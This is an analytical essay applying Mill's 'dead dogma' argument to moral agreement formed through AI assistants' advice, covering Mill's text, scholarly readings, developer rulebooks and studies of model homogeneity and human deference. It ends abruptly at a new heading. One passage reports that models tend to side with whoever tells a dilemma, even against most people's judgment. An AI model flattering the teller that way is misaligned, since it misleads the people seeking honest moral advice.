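# Mill's dead-dogma argument and moral agreement formed through AI advice

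## What Mill argued about opinions held without opposition

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) claimed that even a true opinion becomes a "dead dogma" when nobody seriously contests it. People then hold the opinion without knowing its grounds or what anyone could say against it. Mill contrasted a dead dogma with a "living truth", an opinion whose grounds and meaning people understand and which guides their conduct.

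People now ask AI assistants moral questions, and a handful of companies build the most widely used assistants. If these assistants give similar answers by default, a large population could come to agree on moral questions without ever hearing the agreed view attacked. Whether such agreement would decay as Mill described is an open question. Nobody appears to have measured a population-wide moral consensus produced by AI advice, so any claim about one is an inference from Mill's reasoning and from evidence about its separate steps.

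### Chapter 2 of *On Liberty*

*On Liberty* is a book-length essay on how far society may restrict what individuals think and do. According to W. L. Courtney's introduction, Mill planned it with his wife, Harriet Taylor, who died in 1858, the year before it appeared. David Brink explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* that the old threat to liberty came from rulers who answered to nobody, and that Mill thought democracy brought another, the tyranny of the majority. That tyranny works through public opinion as well as law. Mill thought that in the England of his day, social stigma silenced more people than the courts did.

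The second chapter, "Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion", concerns received opinions, the views that most people in a society accept and few contest. Mill considers that a received opinion may be false, true, or partly true. If it is false, those who silence its critics act as if they could not be mistaken and keep everyone else from correcting the error. If it is partly true, which Mill thought the most common case, the dissenters probably hold some of the missing part. His example is Rousseau, whose eighteenth-century attacks on civilized society contained, in Mill's judgment, more error than the opinions they upset, but also the truths those opinions lacked.

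In the dead-dogma argument, Mill assumes that an opinion is true and asks what it is worth when people hold it without open discussion. The fear that AI assistants will spread mistaken moral views is therefore a separate one, which Mill's remarks on fallibility already address. Testing the dead-dogma argument requires granting that the shared view is right and then asking what could still be wrong with the way people hold it.

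Mill makes this argument in a chapter against censorship, but it also works without a censor. In his closing summary he writes that people will hold even a wholly true opinion as a prejudice unless it "is suffered to be, and actually is, vigorously and earnestly contested". Permission to object is not enough for him, so his description would fit a country with complete freedom of speech where nobody bothers to disagree as well as it would fit one with a state censor. The argument can therefore apply to a person who takes an AI assistant's view on a moral question, even though that person has silenced nobody.

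### Grounds, meaning and conduct

Mill describes three losses in order, beginning with the holder's loss of the grounds of the opinion. Such a person assents without doubt, but knows nothing of the reasons for the opinion and could not defend it against superficial objections. Mill denies that this person knows the truth, and calls the belief "one superstition the more," though it happens to be correct.

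Mill argued that a person has reason to prefer one opinion to another only if they know what supports each and why one case is stronger. Someone who can recite the arguments on one side but cannot answer, or even state, those on the other has no ground for a preference. Mill thought such a person ought to suspend judgment but in practice follows authority or inclination. He said that ninety-nine in a hundred educated people were in this condition. He included those who argue fluently for their opinions, because a person can do that without ever having considered the question from the position of someone who disagrees.

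Mill allows that if people who never heard an opinion challenged forgot only the grounds for it, a critic could call this an intellectual failing that does not affect character. He replies that they also forget what the opinion means, until only "a few phrases retained by rote" remain. The founders of a creed and their first disciples feel its full meaning, which may become even clearer while they are trying to win others over. Once the creed wins or stops spreading, controversy dies down and the next generation inherits the doctrine instead of adopting it. Mill dates the decline from this point. He sees something similar in proverbs, which people repeat all their lives and understand only after some misfortune. He admits that nobody can take in the full meaning of some truths without personal experience. He claims only that people would have understood much more of the proverb if they had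 been used to hearing others argue for and against it.

Finally, Mill argues that opinions held without opposition lose their hold on conduct. His example is how most Christians of his time held the maxims of the New Testament, such as that the poor are blessed, that one should judge nobody, and that one should love one's neighbor as oneself. He insists that these Christians sincerely believe the maxims, "as people believe what they have always heard lauded and never discussed". But when they have to act, they look to the custom of their nation or class, and follow the maxims about as far as their neighbors do. He argues that the early Christians must have held the same maxims quite differently, or their obscure sect would never have become the religion of the Roman empire.

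This is weak evidence. Mill collected no data, and his "not one Christian in a thousand" is a figure of speech. The early Christians chose their religion at some risk, which kept the lukewarm out, so their zeal may reflect who joined more than how opposition affected them. The maxims are also demanding, and a person can fully understand what it would mean to sell everything and give it to the poor, yet decline to do it.

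Mill makes a better comparison in passing. He observes that doctrines peculiar to one sect keep more of their vitality than doctrines common to all sects, partly because believers have to defend the peculiar ones more often. The same believers hold both kinds of doctrine, so differences in who joined the sect cannot explain the contrast. But the observation is only Mill's impression, and he grants that there are "many reasons, doubtless" for the contrast besides opposition. A doctrine may also stay alive because it marks its holders as members of a group.

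In his summary of the chapter, Mill treats the loss of meaning and the loss of effect on conduct as a single point. They are worth separating because a person may fully understand a moral view and fail to live by it, or follow it every day from habit without being able to explain it.

### Two fates of an unexamined belief

Mill gives two accounts of what happens to a belief held without opposition. In one, the belief is weak. Nobody can shut out discussion for ever, and once it starts, beliefs held without conviction are "apt to give way before the slightest semblance of an argument". He adds that when nobody has examined a received opinion, people can still reject it rashly, but it is nearly impossible for them to reject it wisely.

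In the other account, the belief is very strong and persists as a prejudice that argument cannot change. Later in the chapter, Mill likens such a creed to a crust around the mind that keeps out fresh convictions but does nothing for the mind itself.

A belief is fragile only if it gives way when attacked. A belief that has hardened into prejudice has a different fault, and a society full of such beliefs might be stable for centuries. Mill doesn't specify when a belief will collapse and when it will harden. He raises the possibility of collapse, sets it aside, and argues that a rational being should not be content even with a belief that survives as a prejudice. That was enough for his purposes, but the gap matters to anyone who wants to predict how a consensus will behave, because collapse and immovability cover most of what a belief can do under attack, and either result could be taken to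 confirm Mill.

A view's persistence is how long it lasts when nobody attacks it, and its resistance is how well it survives direct argument or other pressure. Suppose that nearly everyone in a town believes younger passengers ought to give up their bus seats to older ones. They mean it and have taught it to their children for decades, but if a visitor asked why, most of them could say little more than that it is right. The view has high persistence. It is also a shallow consensus, meaning a sincere, widespread agreement whose holders mostly cannot give reasons for it or answer common objections.

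Suppose a passenger argues that the custom insults fit people of seventy and is hard on a nurse of twenty-five coming off a night shift. If most of those who hear this drop the custom, its resistance was low, even though it had lasted for decades. If they have no reply but carry on as before, its resistance was high, but they understand it no better than they did. Someone with moral understanding could explain why the custom is right and apply it to new cases. They might answer that it is a rule of thumb for strangers who cannot see one another's needs, and that it allows an exception for the tired nurse. Mill's term "dead dogma" covers both the townspeople who drop the custom and those who keep it without a reply.

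### Why learning the reasons does not suffice

Mill considers the objection that people could be taught the grounds of their opinions along with the opinions, just as students of geometry learn and understand the proofs of theorems that nobody disputes in front of them. He agrees that this works for geometry, because in mathematics "all the argument is on one side" and the learner has no objections to answer. Even in the natural sciences, though, some other explanation of the same facts is always possible, such as an earth-centered astronomy or the phlogiston that chemists once thought burning materials gave off, and the learner has to see why it fails. In morals, religion and politics, Mill reckons that three-fourths of the arguments for any disputed opinion consist in explaining away what seems to favor a different one.

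For Mill, the grounds for a moral view include answers to rival views, so a person who has learned only the supporting reasons has learned the smaller part of the case. An AI assistant that gave only its verdict and good reasons for it would satisfy Mill's objector but not Mill.

Mill contrasts mathematics with every subject "on which difference of opinion is possible", but it is less clear than he suggests how much of morality belongs in the second group. The claim that it is wrong to torture a child for amusement seems closer to a theorem, since it is hard to think of anything to say against it, and by Mill's own test people would lose little if nobody ever contested it. But most of the questions people take to an adviser have reasons on both sides, such as whether to report a colleague or how much an ageing parent may ask of a daughter.

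Mill also cares who states the objections. He thinks it is not enough to hear them from one's own teachers, in the teachers' words and with refutations attached. They must come "from persons who actually believe them" and who argue as hard as they can, or one never feels the full difficulty that the true view has to overcome. When an important truth has no opponents, he says, people must instead imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could devise. So Mill ranks sincere opponents above invented ones, but he does not say how much is lost when only invented ones are available.

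Mill also considers the objection that ordinary people need not be able to answer every clever critic, as long as somebody can and the rest trust the specialists. This is very close to the case of AI advice. The objection defends moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because an adviser states it, not because one sees the reasons for it. Mill compares this arrangement to the Catholic Church's practice of letting trusted clergy read heretical books in order to refute them, while keeping the books from the laity.

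Mill grants the objector everything, but argues that specialists still could not answer objections that nobody was free to voice, and that nobody could tell whether their answers were satisfactory unless the objectors were free to respond. He adds that Protestants, at least in theory, hold each person responsible for choosing their own religion. These points support free discussion, but they do not show that a layperson goes wrong by trusting a well-informed adviser in a society where critics speak freely. To show that, Mill needs his earlier claim that a true belief taken on trust is not knowledge, and the further claim that the missing knowledge matters.

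### What Mill conceded about agreement

If opposition keeps a truth alive, then universal agreement would kill it, and some people would have to stay in error for the good of the rest. Mill asks whether his argument commits him to this and answers, "I affirm no such thing". He expects the number of undisputed doctrines to keep growing as mankind improves, and he thinks human well-being can almost be measured by the number and gravity of the truths that are no longer contested. In his view, the end of serious controversy is good when the accepted opinion is true and harmful when it is false. He calls the loss of opponents "no trifling drawback", though one that does not outweigh the benefit of everyone's recognizing the truth. He asks teachers to find a substitute for the missing opponent, as Socrates did with his questioning.

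If a view that people learned from AI assistants were true, Mill would count their agreement on it as a gain, though one with a drawback. Anyone who cites him against moral consensus as such has therefore misread him.

Mill's concession that the benefit of universal recognition outweighs the loss of debate assumes that the agreement lasts. If the belief gives way to a slight argument, that benefit is lost too, so the value of the concession depends on whether the belief is more likely to last or to give way. Mill also has in mind agreement that comes at the end of a controversy, after at least one generation has worked through the case against the opinion. People who took a view straight from an adviser might have no such generation before them. On some subjects they would, since what assistants tell users about slavery, for instance, draws on a dispute that earlier people argued through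 in full.

### Disputes over what the argument establishes

A writer for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences calls *On Liberty* "anything but airtight" and notes that its admirers have read it in many conflicting ways. Several of these readings bear on the dead-dogma argument.

Brink, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts Mill's reasons for free expression into two groups. The first concerns truth-tracking: free discussion helps people hold more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Brink points out that this condemns only incompetent censorship. It gives no argument against censors who make no mistakes, such as the philosopher-kings of Plato's *Republic* if they suppressed all and only false beliefs. The dead-dogma argument belongs to the second group, which he calls the deliberative rationale. Mill saw human beings as progressive creatures who seek knowledge and not merely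 true belief. A person can acquire a true belief through indoctrination, without exercising judgment, but knowledge also requires justification. Justifying a belief means weighing it against alternatives, and people need one another's objections to do that. Applied to AI advice, Brink's division implies that an assistant that was right about every moral question would still face the deliberative objection, though not the truth-tracking one.

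Mill has a demanding kind of knowledge in mind. According to Macleod (2021), in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, it involves being able to connect a proposition to its grounds and implications, argue against the alternatives and meet counterarguments. Macleod also notices that Mill sometimes treats free discussion as necessary for this knowledge and sometimes as merely conducive to it, a puzzle Macleod leaves open. If opposition is necessary, every unchallenged consensus is a dead dogma, but if it is only conducive, some people could maintain this knowledge of an unchallenged view by other means.

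Mill's summary suggests that opponents are usually, but not always, necessary. He writes that "most of those" who receive an uncontested truth will hold it as a prejudice, and that its meaning will be in danger. He is stricter about the mental work. On any subject outside mathematics and physical science, he says, nobody's opinion deserves to be called knowledge unless the holder has gone through the process that a live controversy would have required, whether other people forced it on him or he did it alone. Together, the passages suggest that this work is indispensable and that opponents are the usual means of getting people to do it.

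Macleod's other point is that Mill argues in this chapter only from the value of knowing the truth. Mill regarded that knowledge as one valuable end among several, to be weighed against the others by how much each contributes to human happiness. For example, he would not have let newspapers print even true accounts of private immorality. Macleod stresses that Mill placed knowledge very high. Even so, proof that AI advice reduces people's moral understanding would not settle whether they should avoid it. If the advice also led them to treat one another better, Mill's method would require weighing that benefit against the loss.

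Robert Simpson rejects the link between opposition and vitality more directly. In his contribution to the symposium *Mill on Freedom of Speech* (Shah and Simpson 2021), he agrees with Mill that attitudes can be more or less alive, but argues that one kind of vitality does not depend on conflict. Parenthood seems to support him. Few parents have ever heard anyone deny that they should look after their children, yet they act on that conviction every day. If Simpson is right, a lack of opponents does not show that a moral view is dead, and one would have to examine the people who hold it to find out.

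Nishi Shah thinks Mill's central argument has little to do with the benefits of debate. On his reading, silencing speech undermines itself because it destroys the grounds that the silencer relies on. Mill does write that complete liberty to contradict an opinion is what justifies people in acting on it. This argument does not seem to apply to agreement that people reach by taking advice while every critic remains free to speak. It would apply if those who took the advice stopped listening to critics, because Shah also gives open-mindedness a role in the argument and denies that anyone ever finishes justifying a belief.

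### The argument applied to AI advice

Some writers have already carried the chapter over to AI. Hedoin, in *AI and Individuality*, connects it with the way people turn information into ideas of their own. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) presents a prototype tool, CONSIDER, whose designers take Mill's account of disagreement as their framework and his warning about dead dogma as part of their reason for building it. To get from Mill to a prediction about a whole society, however, the argument needs steps that he never had to supply. Set out in full, it has five premises:

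1. AI moral defaults agree. An AI moral default is the moral judgment or framing that an assistant gives when the user has not asked for a particular standpoint, and the premise is that the few assistants most people consult have similar ones.
2. People adopt these judgments without their reasons, by moral deference.
3. People who adopt a moral view in this way lack moral understanding of it.
4. Moral views that people hold without understanding are easy to overturn. Their resistance is low, however long they have persisted.
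5. The failures happen together, so that whatever overturns the view in one person overturns it in many others at about the same time.

By this argument, moral agreement formed through AI advice would be shallow and prone to sudden collapse even where the agreed view is true.

Mill is the source of premises 3 and 4, but not of premises 1 and 5. Premise 4 covers only beliefs that give way, leaving out those that harden. Mill described people relying on many separate authorities, each person trusting his own party, sect or class. He remarked that the causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. He did not discuss whether believers who lose a conviction lose it all at once.

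The premises can also fail separately. If the first three are true and the fourth is false, people understand their shared view poorly but are hard to move from it. Mill would still have deplored this agreement, but it would not be fragile. If the fourth is true and the fifth is false, people lose the view here and there, and neighbors who still hold it have a chance to argue them back.

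## What AI moral defaults are and how far they agree

Two AI assistants can agree on a moral question in different ways. They might give the same verdict, appeal to the same few values, or both lay out the arguments and leave the user to choose. Mill's argument applies only if users come away with the same view, and some of these kinds of agreement are much more likely to produce that than others.

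### Where a default comes from

Developers build an AI assistant on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, argue that this training already favors majority opinion, because the model reproduces frequent patterns at the expense of rare ones. The collection also overrepresents dominant languages and ideologies. As a result, they say, models asked for opinions tend to give those of Western, liberal, high-income and highly educated men. Their article is an opinion piece based on other people's studies.

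Developers then train the model on feedback. Usually, people rate its answers, and training makes it produce more of the kinds they rate highly. If the raters like gentle, hedged replies to moral questions, everyone who uses the assistant will get more of them. Sourati and colleagues report that this stage improves models' reasoning but makes their expression less varied.

The feedback can also come from a model. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has written a long statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Claude criticizes and revises its own answers against these principles during training, according to the Techstrong.ai article *Anthropic unveils new constitution for Claude emphasizing understanding over rule following*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude’s Constitution* that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". They list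 several Claude models among its contributors, so the models had some part in writing the principles that shape them.

Rival companies probably train their assistants on much of the same public text, which should make the assistants alike. But each company chooses its own raters and writes its own rules, which could make the assistants differ.

### Verdicts, framings and surveys

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) describes a person whose brother has got into graduate school and asked for help paying for it. The person can afford to help but has two children, and wants to know whether it is all right to refuse.

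An assistant could give the verdict that refusing is fine because parents owe more to their children than to an adult brother. If most assistants gave this answer and most people accepted it on trust, those people would come to share an opinion about what siblings owe each other.

An assistant could also steer the person without giving a verdict. Suppose it replies that only the person can decide, suggests thinking about which boundaries feel comfortable, and offers wording for a kind refusal. This reply treats the money as a matter of personal choice and leaves out any duty to the brother, even though it doesn't call the refusal right. In a family where older siblings customarily pay for younger ones, the dispute is over whether the money is a matter of personal choice. Political opponents also frame moral issues differently. Sourati and colleagues cite research on speeches about abortion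 in the US Senate, where Democrats stressed fairness and rights while Republicans stressed purity and sexual morality.

Or the assistant could survey the possible views without choosing one. It might explain that some people put their own children's security first, that others think relatives should share their good fortune, and that a loan would change the question. This comes closest to what Mill wanted, since the person at least hears the other side, though not from anyone who believes it.

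People who receive a survey of views can still reach different conclusions, so a population that got only surveys might not converge on answers to particular moral questions. It might still converge on a more general view. This is a guess, but someone who gets a balanced list in reply to every hard question could come to think that hard moral questions have no right answers, or that each person's choice settles them. Both positions are contested in philosophy, and these users would have picked one up without hearing anyone argue for it.

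### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants ChatGPT and its other models to behave. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI wants the assistant to describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". It makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, so the assistant should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. OpenAI also wants plain answers where there is no real moral ambiguity. For example, the assistant should say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, or whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war.

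OpenAI therefore prescribes that its assistant survey the main views on contested questions and give verdicts on settled ones. An assistant that followed these rules perfectly would create little new agreement through its verdicts, because it would give them mainly where most people already agree. But deciding which questions are settled is itself a moral judgment. If OpenAI treats a contested question as settled, millions of users get a verdict on it.

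OpenAI also tells the assistant to have no agenda of its own and not to steer the user, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". When a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the company rejects an answer that calls adoption "often considered the better choice" and then lists only reasons in its favor. It approves one that gives the advantages and drawbacks of each option.

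OpenAI's rules on independence of mind are close to Mill in spirit. OpenAI calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". In one example, a user whose feelings have changed asks whether a relationship is over, and OpenAI faults a reply that just says yes, because it answers the question for the user. OpenAI also considers the effect of treating millions of people the same way, and tells the assistant not to avoid a subject if avoiding it in every conversation could push some opinions out of public debate.

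OpenAI's rules on balance ask for the strongest arguments for each position, but with attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". An opinion that few people hold will then get little space. This would have troubled Mill, who thought that if either of two opinions deserved special encouragement, it was the one in the minority at that time and place. A survey of opinions that follows OpenAI's rule could be fair to everybody and still leave a received opinion in much the same position as before.

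OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the rule on moral questions in either revision, though both revisions included small edits that the company did not list.

Anthropic says its central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" who shows judgment and nuance, including under moral uncertainty. This aim alone does not determine what Claude should tell the person with the brother, because some wise people would say what they thought and others would ask a question.

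Written rules also don't guarantee behavior, so finding out whether the defaults agree requires looking at the models' answers. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about how it writes the document, that the Spec is partly a description and partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for measuring how well the company's models follow it.

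### What models answer

Russo and colleagues collected dilemmas posted between July and December 2024 on a Reddit forum where users judge whether the poster is in the right or in the wrong and explain why. Models train on Reddit, so they might repeat replies from their training data. To prevent this, the researchers had a model retell each post without the forum's style, and kept only the 7.2 percent that the model never flagged as resembling a post from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments. The researchers put each dilemma to ten models as many times as people had judged it, then compared how often people and each model judged the conduct acceptable.

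OpenAI's models came closest to the human replies on the forum, with an average gap of 25 percentage points, followed by the Claude models at 28. The models agreed with people when nearly all the people agreed with each other. When people split about evenly, the gap for OpenAI's models rose to about 34 points, because the models often still gave one dominant answer.

Each model was therefore more uniform than the crowd, but the models could still have differed from one another. One could always side with the person who refuses to pay, for example, and another with the brother. Russo and colleagues provide a rough test of this by pooling the verdicts of the different models into what they call a council. On the dilemmas that split people about evenly, the council's split differed from the human one by about 30 points, so roughly four in five of its verdicts must have fallen on the same side.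 If each of the ten models had picked a side at random and stuck to it, the average gap would have been under 15 points. This suggests that the models tended to lean the same way on questions that people found hard, though it is an inference from averages. Several of the ten models also came from the same company, which makes some agreement unsurprising.

The researchers also made the models choose between two verdicts. Under OpenAI's rules, an assistant should usually not take sides on contested questions, so users may seldom see these verdicts.

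Assistants that share a bias might still not lead their users to agree. Russo and colleagues note that models tend to side with whoever tells the story, even when most people would criticize that person, and they rewrote the posts partly to reduce this. If every assistant did this, the person who refuses to pay would hear that refusing is fine, the brother would hear that he has been let down, and the two would disagree more than before.

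The evidence for agreement is stronger on framing. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in people's and models' reasons into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2 percent. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. If that carries over to ordinary conversations, the person with the brother would often hear about a right to choose, whichever assistant they asked.

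Part of this difference may come from style, since models write in polished general terms that are easy to sort under a heading like autonomy, and forum users often don't. The comparison is also between a few models and a crowd, and any single commenter would mention only a few values too. But a crowd is the right comparison for Mill's argument, because the worry is that a few assistants will replace many different advisers. The narrowness can also be reduced. When the researchers gave the models profiles of the values people raise on a given topic, the match with human judgments improved by 64.3 percent.

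In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) studied a related kind of uniformity by having seven models answer 100 philosophical questions as each of 277 professional philosophers would. They gave the models each philosopher's profile, including specialties and doctoral training. They then scored the answers from reject to accept and measured how much the answers to each question varied. The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' imitations. The models also exaggerated the link between philosophers' specialties and their opinions, as if specialists in a field mostly thought alike.

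This experiment measures how well models imitate people, and a model that imitates people poorly could still survey the debate very well for its own users. The human data also have large gaps, because the philosophers answered only about a fifth of the questions. The experiment is relevant to how assistants survey views, because an assistant that underestimates how much experts disagree may describe a live dispute as nearly over, and its users would then think the question is settled.

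There is also evidence that models differ. In Shi and Haupt's results, the answers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied more (variance 0.043) than those of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (0.026), and the philosophers' answers varied most (0.062). Shi and Haupt also cite earlier work by Durmus and colleagues, who found that the spread of opinions differs substantially between models and shifts with the wording of the request. In Russo and colleagues' study, the council had an average gap of 22 points from the human judgments, smaller than that of any single model. Pooling could not have helped if the models had all erred in the same direction on every dilemma.

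Customization can make assistants differ more. OpenAI lets users and outside developers change its assistant's default of giving balanced answers, and acknowledges that a user may not know when a developer has done so. In its example, a developer instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the assistant argues against the policy without mentioning the instruction.

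Even a single company's moral default lasts only as long as the model. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 and automatically moved existing conversations to newer models. Unlike the creeds Mill described, which passed down through generations, an AI moral default could change between one question and the next.

The evidence that models agree is therefore stronger for how they frame moral questions than for the verdicts they reach. Models draw on a narrow set of common values, and when forced to decide a hard case, they seem to favor the same side more often than chance would explain. It is less certain that the assistants people use today would favor the same side unprompted.

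### How many people ask, and whether they converge

It is easier to establish how many people use AI assistants than how many ask them about right and wrong. Sourati and colleagues write that use remains concentrated on a few systems such as ChatGPT, which now generate text for hundreds of millions of users, and that it has grown especially fast outside work. Russo and colleagues say that people increasingly rely on models for moral advice, but they don't report what share of users or conversations this involves.

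Such a share would be hard to define in any case. Someone who asks for help writing a message to the brother may never ask whether refusing is right, yet the draft will contain some view of what that person owes him. Counting only explicit moral questions would miss these cases, but if every request that touches on other people counted, the share would cover most of ordinary life.

No study appears to have measured whether users' own moral views converge across a population. Russo and colleagues and Shi and Haupt measured models' answers. Sourati and colleagues write that studies have found models homogenizing people's language, perspectives and reasoning. In research they describe, models polished Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays. The edited texts became more alike in complexity, and the author's politics, personality, gender or age became harder to predict from them. But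 a person can accept an assistant's wording and keep their own opinion. To show moral convergence, researchers would have to ask many people for their moral views before and after a long period of taking advice, and compare them with similar people who took none. Experiments on how individuals respond to advice cover only part of this.

### Convenience in place of censorship

In Mill's England, dissenters risked stigma or prosecution. An AI assistant does not punish dissenters, but its convenience may mean that people hear less dissent. Suppose the person with the brother has an aunt who thinks refusing is shameful. The aunt is still free to say so, but the person may never ask her, because an assistant replies at once, at any hour, and without telling the rest of the family.

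Mill's complaint that censors assume they cannot be mistaken does not apply to moral agreement formed through AI advice, because nobody has forbidden anything. The arguments against the common view are still available from books, from people who believe them, and from the assistant itself, since OpenAI wants it to argue for almost any position on request. A curious person can find in an afternoon what a censor might have kept from them for life. Assistants may even make dissent easier, because someone who would be ashamed to raise an unpopular view with the neighbors can explore it in private.

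Convenience may be harder to resist than censorship in one respect. People under censorship usually know that someone is hiding something, and a ban can make them want to read the book. Someone who gets a sensible answer from an AI assistant has no such clue that anything is missing. People used to hear a relative's objection whether or not they wanted to, and now they have to look for it. Those who already suspect that there is another side will look, but they have the least need to.

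The contrast is not complete, because companies can also make their assistants refuse to discuss a topic. If the main assistants all refused to discuss the same moral position, their users would be closer to the situation Mill attacked, though they could still find the position elsewhere. OpenAI tells its assistant never to avoid a topic only because it is sensitive or controversial, reasoning that refusing "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

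How much opposition people miss by turning to a convenient assistant depends on whom, if anyone, they would have consulted instead. A person who would have argued with the aunt, a friend and the brother himself loses three opponents who could have answered back. But long before AI assistants existed, Mill thought that nearly all educated people of his time had never properly considered the other side. Someone who would have asked only a like-minded neighbor, or nobody, may hear more against their own view from an assistant's survey than from years of conversation at home.

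## Whether people take AI moral advice for its reasons

Even when an assistant gives someone excellent reasons, the person may take away only the verdict. The argument's second premise is that this usually happens, and that people adopt an assistant's moral judgments by deference.

Psychologists can test part of this by changing one feature of a piece of advice and seeing whether it persuades less. Removing the reasons should make the advice much less persuasive if people respond to those reasons, and making the adviser look incompetent should make it less persuasive if people trust the adviser.

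### The laptop and the uncle

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried both changes in three online studies with participants in the United Kingdom. In one dilemma, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants used a slider to rate what the person should do, from -50 (the selfish option, taking the better offer) to 50 (the altruistic option, keeping the promise). The researchers generated all the advice with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

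In the first study, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. Half believed ChatGPT had written the advice, and half believed it came from Frederick Shields, a supposed philosopher with a PhD. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but attributing the advice to him did not make it more persuasive.

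In the second study, 490 participants answered a dilemma before and after getting advice on it. After their first answer, they tried an assistant called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o instructed to be either very useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't pulling their weight, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants then saw their original dilemma again, with advice that the researchers had prepared earlier and attributed to AdviceAI. Their answers moved by 18.5 points on average. People who had used the useless version moved about as far as the others, although they thought much less of AdviceAI.

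The 18.5 figure appears to count movement in either direction. The published estimates imply a net movement of about 13 points toward the advice. Nobody answered twice without getting advice, so some of the movement may just be people answering inconsistently. But inconsistency alone would not make people who read selfish advice and people who read altruistic advice move in opposite directions.

The potted plants are evidence against one kind of deference, in which people follow an adviser because it has earned their trust. Landes and colleagues saw two remaining explanations. Participants could have found the reasons in the final advice convincing, or followed the recommendation because it looked respectable.

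To separate these, the third study gave 663 participants the useful AdviceAI and then had it recommend the selfish option in one of three ways. In the version with good reasons, it said that the extra $100 could go toward education or new equipment, and that the uncle would probably understand. In the version without reasons, it told them to sell for more money and padded the message by restating the situation. In the version with absurd reasons, it said that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that aliens might abduct the seller as a reward for shrewdness.

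Landes and colleagues found that the bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points toward the selfish option. The good reasons did not persuade people significantly more than the bare recommendation did. The absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way, a result the researchers had not predicted and advise treating with caution. They conclude that people check whether moral advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if nothing looks obviously wrong.

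The good reasons may still have added something, even though the difference was not significant. The published averages imply that advice with good reasons moved people by about 10 points, against 7 for the bare recommendation. That gap could be chance, but a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that it could truly be as large as 7 points, in which case adding the reasons would double the effect of the advice. The study is therefore good evidence that a bare recommendation persuades people, but much weaker evidence that reasons add nothing.

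The shifts were also modest. Participants in these two groups averaged 25 points on the altruistic side before the advice and still averaged 17 afterwards. Most of the time, then, people adjusted their existing opinions rather than adopting the assistant's.

### The same advice from a human

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found a much larger effect of advice in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. In May 2023, they asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five others. Each person first read an answer that ChatGPT had given to this kind of question in December 2022, advising either for or against sacrificing one life to save five. For some participants, the researchers deleted the argument and left only the recommendation. They also told some participants that the answer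 came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

The table gives the percentage in each group who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Supposed adviser | Recommendation | With argument | Without argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sacrifice one | 70 | 77 |
| ChatGPT | Do not | 27 | 23 |
| Moral adviser | Sacrifice one | 75 | 78 |
| Moral adviser | Do not | 18 | 19 |

The recommendation made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, and removing the argument made no significant difference, though people found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument. Similarly, Landes and colleagues found that participants who got good reasons were more likely to say the advice had made them rethink their answer, but it had not moved them significantly further.

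Krügel and colleagues suggest that a moral dilemma is a burden and that people welcome any advice that lifts it, then persuade themselves that the advice was sound. Their evidence is that, among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated their adviser's moral authority lower than those who thought it came from a moral adviser, but rated the identical text as more plausible. The researchers think the ChatGPT group was making up for following a source without authority. This interpretation rests on a small difference in ratings, and nobody measured whether the advice relieved a burden. The published version, *Justification optional* (2026), claims only that advice might offer "an easy way to escape from a moral dilemma".

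People may not realize that advice has influenced them. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* describes an earlier experiment by the same team, in which 80 percent of participants denied that the advice had affected their answers. When they said what they would have answered without it, they still tended to agree with whichever advice they had read. Someone who believes they reached a view alone has little reason to look for the arguments behind it.

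Since people treated a supposed human adviser the same way, their deference may have more to do with advice than with AI. Wolff's doctoral dissertation, with four studies, similarly found no meaningful difference in persuasiveness between AI and human advisers. Mill had already seen people trusting their party, sect or class. If he was right, AI assistants could produce a shallow consensus without making anybody more deferential, just by giving the same advice to people who used to get different advice.

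In the experiments by Landes and Krügel, ChatGPT also wrote the advice labelled as human. Neither experiment compares an assistant with a real aunt, who knows the family, has her own opinions and may be annoyed if her nephew ignores them.

### Experiments in which reasons seemed to matter

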